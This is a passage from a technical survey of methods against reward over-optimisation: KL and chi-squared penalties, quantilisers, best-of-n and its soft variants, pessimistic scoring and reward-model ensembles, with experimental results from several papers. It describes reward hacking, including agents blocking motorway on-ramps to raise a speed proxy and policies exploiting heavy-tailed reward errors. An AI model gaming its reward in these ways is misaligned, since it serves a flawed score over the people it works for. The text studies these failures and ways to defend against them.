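Eysenbach and Levine's original version of the adversary is odder still, because it can only raise rewards. In their example, two choices have rewards of 2 and 1, and with β = 1 the exponential policy takes the better one 73 percent of the time. Their worst-case adversary changes both rewards to 2.31, while the one in Brekelmans and colleagues' version changes both to 1.62. The policy is the same in both cases, and the difference of ln 2 is the constant that separates an entropy bonus from a KL penalty. Brekelmans and colleagues argue that this restriction to increases makes the entropy version's conclusions misleading. It had led Eysenbach and Levine to suggest that a stronger entropy bonus might make a policy less robust, whereas in the KL version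 a stronger penalty covers a larger set of errors.

A theorem by Husain and colleagues says that a penalised policy is optimal for the worst-case reward. In the example, both choices are worth 1.62 under that reward, so every policy is optimal for it, including one that always takes the first choice. The mixture of 73 and 27 percent matters because it stops the adversary from gaining by changing the rewards differently.

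In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach and Levine (2021) tested the idea on simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm had to insert a peg in a hole, and they searched for the worst place to move the hole. When they moved it by 1.5 or 2 centimetres, only the agent trained with an entropy bonus still succeeded, because it had learned many routes to the goal. In another test, an adversary changed the rewards in four standard movement tasks, and again only the agent with the entropy bonus did well.

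The test with changed rewards is weaker evidence than the peg test. The adversary's worst-case reward is the original reward minus ln π(a). Its average under π is the average original reward plus the entropy, which is exactly what the agent with the bonus was trained to maximise. The 2021 paper also stresses that robustness appears only with fairly large entropy bonuses. Developers often discard the randomness after training. Eysenbach and Levine observed in 2019 that many papers on the method evaluate a deterministic version of the learned policy.

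### When extreme scores cost almost nothing

A low KL divergence doesn't guarantee that a policy has gained any true reward. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base distribution, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

They construct such a policy by choosing a very high score t and giving answers that score above t a total probability of c/t, for some constant c. These answers add at least about c to the average score. Their contribution to the KL divergence is roughly their new probability times the logarithm of the density ratio. If the tail is heavy, this product goes to zero as t increases, because the probability shrinks in proportion to 1/t while the logarithm grows more slowly than t.

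Suppose the chance that an answer from the base model scores above t is 1/t³ for every t above 1, and c is 10:

| Score t | New probability of a score above t | Density ratio | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 million | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 trillion | 0.0003 | 100 million |

The chi-squared divergence is the average density ratio under the new policy, minus one. Both policies raise the average score by more than 10. The second policy's KL divergence from the base model is close to zero, although it makes some answers 10 trillion times as likely. If the chance of a score above t fell as e^(−t) instead, the same gain would need a KL divergence of about 10.

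The effect on the true reward depends on its own distribution. If high true rewards become rare at least exponentially fast, a policy with a tiny KL divergence can't raise the average true reward noticeably above the base model's. Kwa and colleagues call this combination of a huge proxy reward and no true gain "catastrophic Goodhart". The name can mislead, since the true reward may stay where it was, though it can also fall a long way. If every exploited answer did as much harm as its score, both policies in the table would lose more than 10 on average.

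With heavy tails, the exponential policy doesn't exist, because Z is infinite for every β above 0. The outcome then depends on the details of training, and a run may not end at a policy with a tiny divergence, as Kwa and colleagues note. They expect that if developers hold the divergence at a fixed level, training will make the exploited answers more extreme instead of more frequent, and reduce ordinary quality.

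By contrast, if the error and the true reward are light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the average true reward without limit. Kwa and colleagues concede that independence seems to fail in practice. For example, a language model's evaluator may overrate answers that sound confident but are wrong.

Quantilisers also lose their advantage under heavy-tailed errors, though they keep their limit on harm. Kwa and colleagues consider an agent that accepts only answers scoring above a threshold. They show that if the error is independent of the true reward and has a much heavier tail, the average true reward returns to the base level as the threshold rises. For example, suppose true rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a random 1 percent of answers get an extra 1,000 points by mistake. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 gets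 an average true reward of 0.91, because nine in ten of its draws are answers with high true rewards. With q = 0.01, it draws only the wrongly scored answers, whose true rewards average 0.5, the same as the base distribution.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have heavy-tailed scores, using two open reward models built on language models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with the larger one. The scores for the chat model's texts looked roughly normal, which suggests a light tail. The larger model's scores for random strings were harder to classify.

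Samples of this size reveal little about answers that occur once in a million draws, so the paper also uses a direct search for high-scoring strings. The best string found was so unlikely that using it 1 percent of the time would produce a KL divergence of 13.35 while raising the average score by only about 0.03. For the same divergence, a quantiliser could draw from the best 1 in 630,000 of the chat model's own answers. The search therefore found no exploit that would greatly raise that reward model's score at a small KL divergence, but it may have missed one. A light-tailed score also suggests a light-tailed error without proving it. The paper concludes that the KL penalty alone can't explain why training on imperfect reward models has worked as well as it has.

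### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence penalises large density ratios much more heavily. With L(a) = π(a)/D(a) for the density ratio, it is

χ²(π‖D) = E_π[L] − 1 = E_D[(L − 1)²]

If a policy makes an answer a million times more likely than the base policy does, that answer adds about 13.8 times its probability under the new policy to the KL divergence, but about a million times that probability to the chi-squared divergence.

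This divergence limits hidden costs through the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. Let c be the hidden cost, with mean k and standard deviation σ under the base distribution. Since L − 1 averages zero under D,

E_π[c] − k = E_D[(L − 1)(c − k)] ≤ σ √χ²

The chi-squared bound allows hidden benefits as well as hidden costs, unlike a quantiliser's 1/q bound. If a designer knows only that errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the 1/q bound gives no guarantee, but the chi-squared bound limits the average loss to 0.3 for a quantiliser with q = 0.1.

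The bound is much weaker for rare disasters. In the 10,000-plan example, σ is 1.02. At q = 0.14 the bound allows an average cost of 2.5, while the 1/q bound equals the actual cost, 0.073. The bounds differ because σ could also be 1.02 if every plan in the top 14 percent were 2.5 points worse than its score and the other plans were better than their scores.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, express the designer's knowledge as a correlation. They call a score an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward under the base policy is r, with r above zero. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − r², and applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the remainder gives

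true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²))

If a policy's proxy gain is larger than the square root, its true reward must be higher than the base policy's. The theorem requires that the policy never does anything the base policy would never do.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, find the exact worst case over all true rewards with a given correlation:

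true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − (proxy gain)²)

This bound is tighter, but both bounds become positive at the same point, so they certify the same policies as improvements on the base policy. They rank policies differently, so an agent that maximises the exact bound can get a better guarantee.

The designer has to know r to use either bound. In the 10,000-plan example, r is 0.23 because the flawed plan accounts for most of the variance in true value. A test on 100 random plans would almost certainly miss that plan. If the flawed plan scores 10, r is −0.04, so the score isn't a proxy by this definition.

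Penalising the chi-squared divergence gives a policy whose density ratio is zero below some cut-off and rises linearly with the score above it. A quantiliser's density ratio jumps from 0 to 1/q and stays there, while an exponential policy's grows at an increasing rate. The table gives the highest average true value each kind of policy can reach in the 10,000-plan example.

| Policy | Flawed plan scores 1 | Flawed plan scores 2 | Flawed plan scores 10 |
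|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (KL penalty) | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Linear (chi-squared penalty) | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Quantiliser | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

### Blocked on-ramps and too little insulin

Laidlaw and colleagues tested both penalties in five environments with faulty proxy rewards. In a traffic simulator, a few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers. The true reward is short journey times for everyone, and the proxy is average speed. An agent that maximised the proxy used its cars to block the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely but the cars stuck on the ramps never got on. In another environment, a controller gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, and the proxy is weighted towards the cost of the insulin over the patients' health.

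The insulin task also shows a weakness in how developers usually apply KL penalties. Developers compare the policy's actions with the base policy's in each situation the policy reaches. A controller that always gives slightly less insulin than the base policy receives only a small penalty, but the differences add up until the patients' glucose is far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise differences in the occupancy measure, which is the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits over time. For a chatbot that gives one answer and stops, the two comparisons are equivalent.

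The table shows the median true reward over five runs, with higher numbers better.

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
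| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same | 16.94 | not run |

Every agent without a penalty did much worse than the base policy. Of the two changes to the usual penalty, measuring occupancy accounts for nearly all the improvement in the insulin task, while switching to chi-squared matters more in the tomato task. For the language model, the difference of 0.13 is less than half the standard deviation between runs with a KL penalty, which was 0.27.

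The advantage of chi-squared also depends on whether the penalty covers actions as well as states. When Laidlaw and colleagues compared only the states visited, the KL penalty did better than chi-squared in pandemic control (−10.24 against −10.68) and by a wide margin in the median traffic run (−1.34 against −2.18), although KL's traffic results varied enormously between runs.

All these figures come from the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. Liu and colleagues object that a designer can't choose the strength this way, because she doesn't see the true reward. They also found that Laidlaw and colleagues too rarely updated the network that estimates the density ratios. This network learns to tell the policy's behaviour from the base policy's, and is needed because the occupancy divergence can't be computed directly. The policy still visited states that the base policy never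 reaches, where the penalty should in theory be unlimited but the network underestimated it. Training the network for longer greatly reduced these visits.

Liu and colleagues' method, which maximises their exact bound, had the best worst-case reward in their experiments, partly because they measured the worst case with the same bound. They excluded from this calculation any run that entered states the base policy never visits, where the theory allows unlimited harm, but they reported how often each policy entered such states.

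### The same policies under three measures

Best-of-n, a common way to use a score without further training, draws n candidates from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. If no scores tie, a choice that scores higher than a fraction x of the base distribution has a density ratio of n·x^(n−1), because it could be any of the n candidates and the other n − 1 must all score lower. Integrating over x gives the divergences in the table. The last column assumes scores spread evenly from 0 to 1.

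| Policy | Largest density ratio | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiliser | 1/q | ln(1/q) | 1/q − 1 | 1 − q/2 |
| Best-of-n | n | ln n − (n − 1)/n | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | n/(n + 1) |
| Quantiliser, q = 0.1 | 10 | 2.30 | 9.0 | 0.95 |
| Linear, same largest ratio | 10 | 1.80 | 5.7 | 0.93 |
| Best of 10 | 10 | 1.40 | 4.3 | 0.91 |
| Exponential, β = 10 | 10 | 1.30 | 4.0 | 0.90 |

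The quantiliser has the largest KL and chi-squared divergences of the four policies, but all four have the same worst-case factor for hidden costs, and the quantiliser has the highest score. The ranking depends on the measure because each kind of penalty is best under its own measure. The exponential policy has the highest possible average score for a given KL divergence, and the linear policy has the highest possible average score for a given chi-squared divergence.

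The choice between these methods depends on what the designer knows about the errors. A quantiliser is justified if the average hidden cost is limited and there are no hidden benefits, and a chi-squared penalty is justified if the standard deviation of the errors is limited. A KL penalty requires a limit on the average of exp(βc), which a single rare and very large error can exceed.

When scores are evenly spread, best-of-n is almost the same as an exponential policy. Best-of-10 and the exponential policy with β = 11 both have an average score of 0.909 and a KL divergence of 1.40. The two policies differ much more when one score is far above the rest. The exponential policy's density ratio for that choice can grow until the policy picks almost nothing else, while best-of-n uses only the ranking and never raises any choice's probability by more than a factor of n.

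## Random selection among sampled answers: best-of-n and its softer versions

Best-of-n draws n candidates at random from a base model and keeps the highest-scoring one, so it is a randomised policy. It avoids a rare flawed answer whenever that answer is not among the candidates. A larger n gives better answers but also makes the flawed one more likely to appear.

### Nine plans out of 10,000

Best-of-n can select an answer only if it is one of the n samples. An answer a with base probability D(a) has at most an n × D(a) chance of being sampled, so its density ratio (its probability under best-of-n divided by D(a)) is at most n. If hidden harm is never negative and averages k under the base distribution, it averages at most nk under best-of-n. These bounds hold for any way of selecting among the n samples, including random selection.

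In the 10,000-plan example, the flawed plan has the highest score, so it wins whenever it is a candidate. This happens in about n runs out of 10,000. In the other runs, the winner is the best of n sound plans, whose true value averages n/(n + 1). The average true value across all runs is therefore about n/(n + 1) − 0.01n.

| n | Chance of picking the flawed plan | Average value of the sound plans picked | Average true value |
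|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.04% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.09% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 0.2% | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99 | −0.015 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.00 | −63 |

The best value, 0.81 at n = 9, is a little below the best quantiliser's 0.86. A quantiliser with a largest density ratio of 9 averages 0.85, because it makes every plan in the top ninth nine times more likely, while best-of-9 does this only for plans at the very top of the ranking. However, best-of-9 needs only nine candidates, and an agent that approximates a quantiliser by sampling may need hundreds.

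### The rise and fall of true quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the same rise and fall in language models. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels.

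Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The gain in true reward closely followed the formula

gain = d(a − b·d)

where a and b depend on the proxy model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If the peak came at a divergence of 2, for example, the best n would be about 19 and the gain would disappear at about n = 8,100. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

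They also point out that ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the true reward and an independent error are both normally distributed, a higher score always means a higher expected true reward, so the top candidate is still the best one to pick. For the true reward to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern, for instance by getting worse towards the top of the ranking.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of training data can support. In their model, true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all possible responses suits any given prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of K, the gain over the base policy is at most

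σ √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. Whether or not a selection method is random, its gain can't exceed what an agent would get by always picking the best suitable response among those compared. Raising this limit takes many more comparisons, since going from 10 to 10,000 relevant ones only about doubles it.

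Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The fitted law explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation. It describes where improvement stops but not how far the true reward falls when optimisation continues.

### One turning point, or several

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, tried to prove a theorem that, as n grows, the average true reward either keeps moving in one direction or has exactly one turning point. They describe each answer by its proxy rank u, the share of the base distribution that scores lower. The paper lists four possible patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline.

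In the paper's toy example, the true reward is proportional to u¹²(1 − u), where u is an answer's rank by score, and is scaled to a maximum of 1. True reward rises with rank up to about 0.92, then falls rapidly. The paper's formula gives an average true reward of 0.19 at n = 1, 0.68 at n = 12 or 13, and 0.32 at n = 80.

The theorem fails for some bounded true rewards, although it is stated for all of them. Suppose the true reward at rank u is u − 1.7757u² + 0.9237u³, which rises, dips and rises again. Its average under best-of-n is 0.139 at n = 1, 0.148 at n = 2, 0.140 at n = 10 and 0.146 at n = 100, so the average has two turning points. The proof goes wrong by applying a result about averages of a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

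The conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once as the proxy rank increases. This is plausible when the proxy score is a good guide for ordinary answers and fails only for extreme ones. A designer who can't assume this should check a wide range of n instead of stopping at the first peak.

### Softer ways to pick a winner

Soft best-of-n also draws n candidates, but it picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(β × its score). At β = 0, this is the same as drawing one answer from the base model, and as β grows, it approaches best-of-n. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) shows that the KL distance between soft best-of-n and the exponential policy, the best policy under a KL penalty, shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Developers can't compute the exponential policy directly for a language model, because it requires a sum over all possible answers.

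Soft best-of-n can be safer than the exponential policy it approximates, because its density ratio never exceeds n. In the version of the 10,000-plan example where the flawed plan scores 10, the exponential policy with β = 1.2 picks that plan 89 percent of the time. Soft best-of-100 with the same β picks it only about 1 percent of the time, because the plan is rarely among the 100 candidates.

Drawing fewer candidates can be better than picking softly among many. With the flawed plan back at a score of 2, the best choice of β raises the average for 100 candidates from −0.015 to about 0.54, but taking the best of nine gives 0.81. When a false score is far above the rest, softening the choice reduces the probability of picking good plans long before it reduces that of picking the bad one.

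*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) bounds the regret of soft best-of-n in terms of the proxy's error and finds that softening helps most when the proxy is poor.

Khalaf and colleagues propose another variant, Best-of-Poisson, which keeps the highest-scoring candidate but makes the number of candidates random. It draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, adds one, and runs best-of-n with the result. The winner has a rank below u only if every candidate does, which has probability u·exp(−μ(1 − u)). Differentiating this gives the density ratio:

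(1 + μu) exp(−μ(1 − u))

The ratio is highest at the top of the ranking, where it equals μ + 1, the average number of candidates. If scores are evenly spread, Best-of-Poisson's KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average score. Best-of-Poisson has only one setting to choose, yet it almost matches the exponential policy. In the 10,000-plan example, it reaches about 0.80.

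### Finding the turning point with HedgeTune

The best n, β or μ depends on how the true reward changes with the proxy rank, which the proxy reward alone can't reveal. HedgeTune, the tuning method in the same paper, therefore needs a sample of answers with both proxy and true rewards. The true rewards could come from a stronger reward model that is too expensive for everyday use. The method has three steps:

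1. Convert the proxy rewards to ranks between 0 and 1.
2. Use the sample to estimate how the average true reward changes as the setting increases.
3. Find the setting at which this rate of change is zero.

In soft best-of-n, as selection becomes sharper, expected true reward changes at a rate equal to the average covariance between true reward and proxy rank among the candidates, weighted by their chances of being picked. As long as this covariance is positive, higher-scoring candidates still tend to be better, and sharper selection raises expected true reward. Khalaf and colleagues say that their guarantee of a turning point doesn't extend to soft best-of-n, which makes the search for one harder.

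Khalaf and colleagues first tested the methods with a deliberately damaged score. A Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, and a second model's scores for them served as the true reward. The researchers then created a proxy by reversing the order of the top-scoring summaries. They measured how often the chosen summary beat a random one by at least 10 percent in true reward. Even when only the top 5 percent were reversed, a well-chosen β improved this measure by about 10 percent over best-of-n once there were about 50 candidates.

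In the second test, Khalaf and colleagues took 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts and used AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, as the true reward. They trained proxy models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, with either correct labels or 25 percent of the labels wrong. Over-optimisation was worse with wrong labels and with less data. When over-optimisation occurred, soft best-of-n with a suitable β reached the same peak as best-of-n and then stayed nearly level as n grew. In some runs, the true reward fell from the start, so the best setting was to ignore the proxy.

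HedgeTune can't correct an error that its sample doesn't contain. A sample of 100 plans from the 10,000 would almost certainly miss the flawed one, so HedgeTune would find no turning point and recommend the largest n available.

A designer who has a good sample may not need to choose randomly among the candidates. In the toy example with 80 candidates, a fixed rule that takes the seventh-highest score averages 0.93, compared with 0.68 for best-of-n at its best n. The averaging argument applies here too, because a designer who knows how true reward varies with rank can pick the rank where it is highest. Softening is more useful when she knows that some of the top scores are suspect but not which ones.

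### Seventy-five candidate movements for a robot

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on simulated robots. They used π0.5, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements. A verifier simulated the next five control steps of each sequence and scored it, weighting safety and task progress equally. The robot carried out the chosen sequence and then planned again.

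The test covered 60 cases, which included handing objects to people and working around obstacles, with ten runs each. A run counted as a safe completion if the robot finished the task without breaking a safety rule, such as touching a person's hand. Khattar and colleagues added one of three errors to the verifier, while the robot's actual surroundings stayed the same:

- Position noise shifted the predicted positions of objects at random, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction.
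- Under-responsive dynamics made the simulated arm react too weakly to commands.
- Over-responsive dynamics made it react too strongly.

Without a verifier, the robot completed 43.8 percent of runs safely and broke a rule in 10.3 percent. Taking the best of 75 candidates with an accurate verifier raised safe completion to 49.8 percent and lowered rule-breaking to 4.5 percent. With the faulty verifiers, the averages were 47.0 and 9.1 percent, still slightly better than with no selection.

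In some groups of tasks, however, adding candidates made results worse. In the hardest tasks near people, with over-responsive dynamics, safe completion fell from 82 percent with 30 candidates to 70 percent with 75, and violations rose from 10 to 18 percent. Khattar and colleagues chose such groups after seeing the results, but this decline also appeared when they increased the number of runs per case to 18.

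They then replaced the hard choice among 75 candidates with a soft one, at β = 0.5, 2, 8 and 16. They first divided the scores by their typical spread so that β meant roughly the same thing for each error. The table gives the soft setting they highlight for each error.

| Verifier error | Safe completion, best of 75 | Safe completion, soft choice | Violations, best of 75 | Violations, soft choice |
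|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-responsive (β = 8) | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Under-responsive (β = 16) | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Position noise (β = 2) | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

No single β was best for both measures under every error, and Khattar and colleagues call the method a modest mitigation. Even this may overstate the benefit. If the 600 runs behind each figure are independent, the two larger gains in safe completion are only about one and a half standard errors. Picking the best of several settings on the same runs also slightly inflates the measured gains.

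Both soft results for the dynamics errors are higher than the 49.8 percent for a hard choice with an accurate verifier, so undoing the verifier's errors can't be the whole explanation. Chance may have contributed. The accurate verifier is also imperfect, since it looks only five steps ahead and its score is a proxy for finishing the whole task safely.

The small gain under position noise fits the point about ordinary noise. The scores varied more than four times as much under this error as under the other two, which suggests that most of the variation was noise. If such noise is independent of the candidates' quality, the top-scoring candidate is still the best guess, however unreliable the score, so softening the choice corrects little.

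### Recalibrating the score

Khattar and colleagues also tried changing the score itself, using a method from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026). This method combines several scores, including the base model's probability for each answer, and chooses their weights using a small sample with known true rewards. A weight can be negative, which is useful if a score is wrong more often than chance. HedgeTune for soft best-of-n is essentially the special case with one proxy reward, a fixed weight on the base model and no negative weights.

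Wang and colleagues tested the method on school mathematics problems. One of four language models wrote up to 200 answers to each problem, and the combined score used all four models' probabilities. The researchers set the weights on 200 problems, then used the other 1,119 to compare a soft choice with picking the answer that had the highest combined score.

| Model that wrote the answers | One random answer | Soft choice | Highest combined score |
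|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 60.1% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 64.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% |

Always picking the top-scoring candidate was more accurate than choosing at random with every model, though only slightly with the strongest. Once the score had been corrected with true rewards, there was less reason to avoid the top candidate, and random choice mostly added mistakes.

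For the robots, Khattar and colleagues fitted new weights for safety and progress and kept the soft choice with β = 16. In the difficult tasks near people with over-responsive dynamics, safe completions rose from 34 to 43 out of 50 runs and violations fell from six to two. The overall results were mixed:

| Verifier error | Safe completion, old and new weights | Violations, old and new weights |
|---|---|---|
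| Over-responsive | 52.3% → 53.9% | 5.4% → 4.4% |
| Under-responsive | 54.2% → 48.8% | 3.2% → 5.1% |
| Position noise | 45.5% → 47.7% | 8.5% → 9.2% |

The sample may have been too narrow. For the two dynamics errors, Khattar and colleagues fitted the weights on 90 decisions from only three cases and left those cases out of the comparison. For position noise, they used all 60 cases for both fitting and testing, and violations still rose. The fitted weight on safety there was zero, so the robot chose its movements by predicted progress alone. They also made the choice less random in testing than in fitting, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

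### Too soft a choice, and errors that candidates share

At β = 0.5, the robots lost most of the benefit of the verifier. A candidate one standard deviation above the average score is then only 1.6 times as likely to be chosen as an average one. If scores are normally distributed, the chosen candidate is on average about half a standard deviation above the mean, compared with about 2.4 for the best of 75. The soft choice avoids some overrated candidates, but it also passes over many that are truly better.

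A very high β leaves too little randomness in the selection. At β = 16, a candidate half a standard deviation below the best is about 3,000 times less likely to be chosen than the best, so the random draw affects the choice only when several candidates are nearly tied.

No value of β works well if most of the top candidates have the same fault. Suppose 2 percent of a base model's answers contain a flaw that makes them score higher than every sound answer. Best-of-75 picks a flawed answer whenever the candidates include one, which happens 78 percent of the time. An even draw from the ten highest-scoring candidates lowers this to 15 percent. But if 20 percent of the base model's answers have the flaw, flawed answers usually fill all ten places, and the same draw picks one about 99 percent of the time. Drawing evenly from all 75 would reduce this to 20 percent, but the score would then have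 no effect on the choice.

Combining several scores has a similar limit. In a simplified model by Wang and colleagues, adding enough scores with independent errors brings accuracy as close to 100 percent as desired. If the errors are correlated, accuracy levels off below 100 percent, however many scores the designer adds.

In the robot experiments, Khattar and colleagues counted errors of this kind, where the verifier predicted no violation but the chosen movement caused one. As the number of candidates increased from 5 to 75, the count rose from 17 to 50 with under-responsive dynamics and from 16 to 42 with over-responsive dynamics. For position noise, they applied a stricter rule to saved decisions, rejecting every candidate with a predicted violation before choosing the one with the most progress. The count still rose from 95 to 161. A filter based on the verifier's predictions couldn't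 remove these movements because the verifier had rated them as safe. A random draw could avoid them only when enough of the other high-scoring candidates were actually safe.

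## Pessimism and cross-checking as alternatives to random choice

A quantiliser protects against errors without any information about which scores are wrong, but a designer who has such information can use pessimistic optimisation or cross-checking instead. Pessimistic optimisation lowers the scores that seem unreliable and then picks the option with the highest adjusted score. Cross-checking compares several observations of the same reward. Both methods can get closer to the best possible result than a random draw can, but they fail when the information is missing or wrong.

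### A penalty for uncertain scores

A pessimistic agent picks the option a with the highest value of

U(a) − λα(a)

Here U(a) is the proxy reward, α(a) measures how uncertain that reward is, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The method works only if α(a) is large where U(a) is too high and small for at least some of the good options.

In the example with 10,000 plans, suppose α is 1 for the flawed plan and 0 for the rest. The flawed plan scores 2 and the best sound plan about 1, so any λ above 1 puts the flawed plan below it. The agent then takes the best sound plan and gets about 1. If α is 0 for the flawed plan as well, the agent is an ordinary maximiser, so it takes the flawed plan and gets −100.

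False alarms do little damage. If the signal also flagged half of the sound plans at random, the best unflagged plan would still be worth more than 0.999 on average. Missed flaws do far more damage. An agent whose signal misses the flawed plan with probability m averages 1 − 101m, so it beats the best quantiliser's 0.86 only if the signal misses less than about once in 700 cases. If the signal misses more than once in 200, the agent does worse than one that ignores the score. The quantiliser needs no signal, but it averages 0.14 less than an agent with a perfect one.

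A designer can also combine the two methods by ranking the plans by their penalised scores and then drawing at random from the top 14 percent. This averages 0.93 if the signal detects the flawed plan and 0.86 if it doesn't. If the signal misses the flawed plan one time in ten, the combination averages 0.92, while the pessimistic maximiser averages −9.1.

### Disagreement between reward models

An early source of such a signal was an ensemble, a group of reward models trained for the same task. The designer can take the lowest of their scores, or subtract a penalty when they disagree. Suppose each of five models has a one in ten chance of missing what is wrong with the flawed plan. If their mistakes are independent, all five miss it once in 100,000 cases. If they learned from the same misleading data and always make the same mistakes, all five miss it one time in ten, and their agreement makes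 the false score look reliable.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) cite 2023 work by Jacob Eisenstein and others, who found that ensembles reduce over-optimisation but do not eliminate it. Yu, Wu and Block add that training several reward models is often too expensive, and they propose a signal that needs only one.

### Caution, or curiosity in reverse

Some exploring agents receive a bonus for reaching situations whose features they predict badly, a technique called curiosity. Yu and colleagues turn the bonus into a penalty and call the result caution. It works as follows:

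1. Take the activations in one internal layer of the reward model as a description of each answer.
2. Train a second network to predict these activations, using answers that the language model wrote to ordinary training questions. This step needs no human labels.
3. For each new candidate answer, use the squared prediction error as α.
4. Pick the candidate with the highest penalised score.

The second network should predict well for familiar kinds of answer and badly for unusual ones, where the reward model is also more likely to be wrong.

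Yu and colleagues tested this on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with up to 512 candidates per question. They trained the second network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any number of candidates, then the accuracy with 512.

| Questions | Score alone | Penalty alone | Score minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
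| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

On school mathematics, the penalty raised accuracy with 512 candidates by 9.6 percentage points. The paper's larger figure, a 15.5 percent improvement, compares the penalty's best result at any number of candidates with the reward model's result at 512. The paper also says that accuracy with the penalty rises steadily as candidates are added, but its table shows a fall of 1.5 points from the peak.

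The results in the middle column complicate the case for pessimism. Picking the most familiar-looking answer and ignoring the reward model did nearly as well as pessimism on school mathematics and better on the other two sets. Most of the gain therefore came from avoiding unusual answers, and on BigBench-Hard using the reward model's score lowered accuracy by 11 points at 512 candidates. Some of the benefit may come from formatting. In one of the paper's examples, the answer the reward model scored highest among 1,000 was long, wrong and not in the required format, and the penalty lowered it to 996th place.

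Accuracy depended heavily on which features the second network had to predict. When they came from a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model, accuracy with 512 candidates never exceeded 74.9 percent. Larger predictors matched the reward model's features more closely but reached only 78 to 80 percent accuracy, compared with 81 to 82 percent for smaller ones. Yu and colleagues suggest that the larger networks also predicted unusual answers well, so those answers no longer stood out.

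They also prove a theorem for a simplified model in which each answer is a list of normally distributed features. The reward model correctly scores the features that determine the true reward, but it also responds to irrelevant ones. If α grows roughly in proportion to an answer's departure in the irrelevant features, and λ is large enough, the expected gap in true reward between the chosen answer and the best candidate stays below a limit that doesn't depend on the number of candidates. Under best-of-n, the gap keeps growing as candidates are added. If the irrelevant features add as much variation to the score as the true reward does, best-of-n gets only 71 percent of the best candidate's true reward on average.

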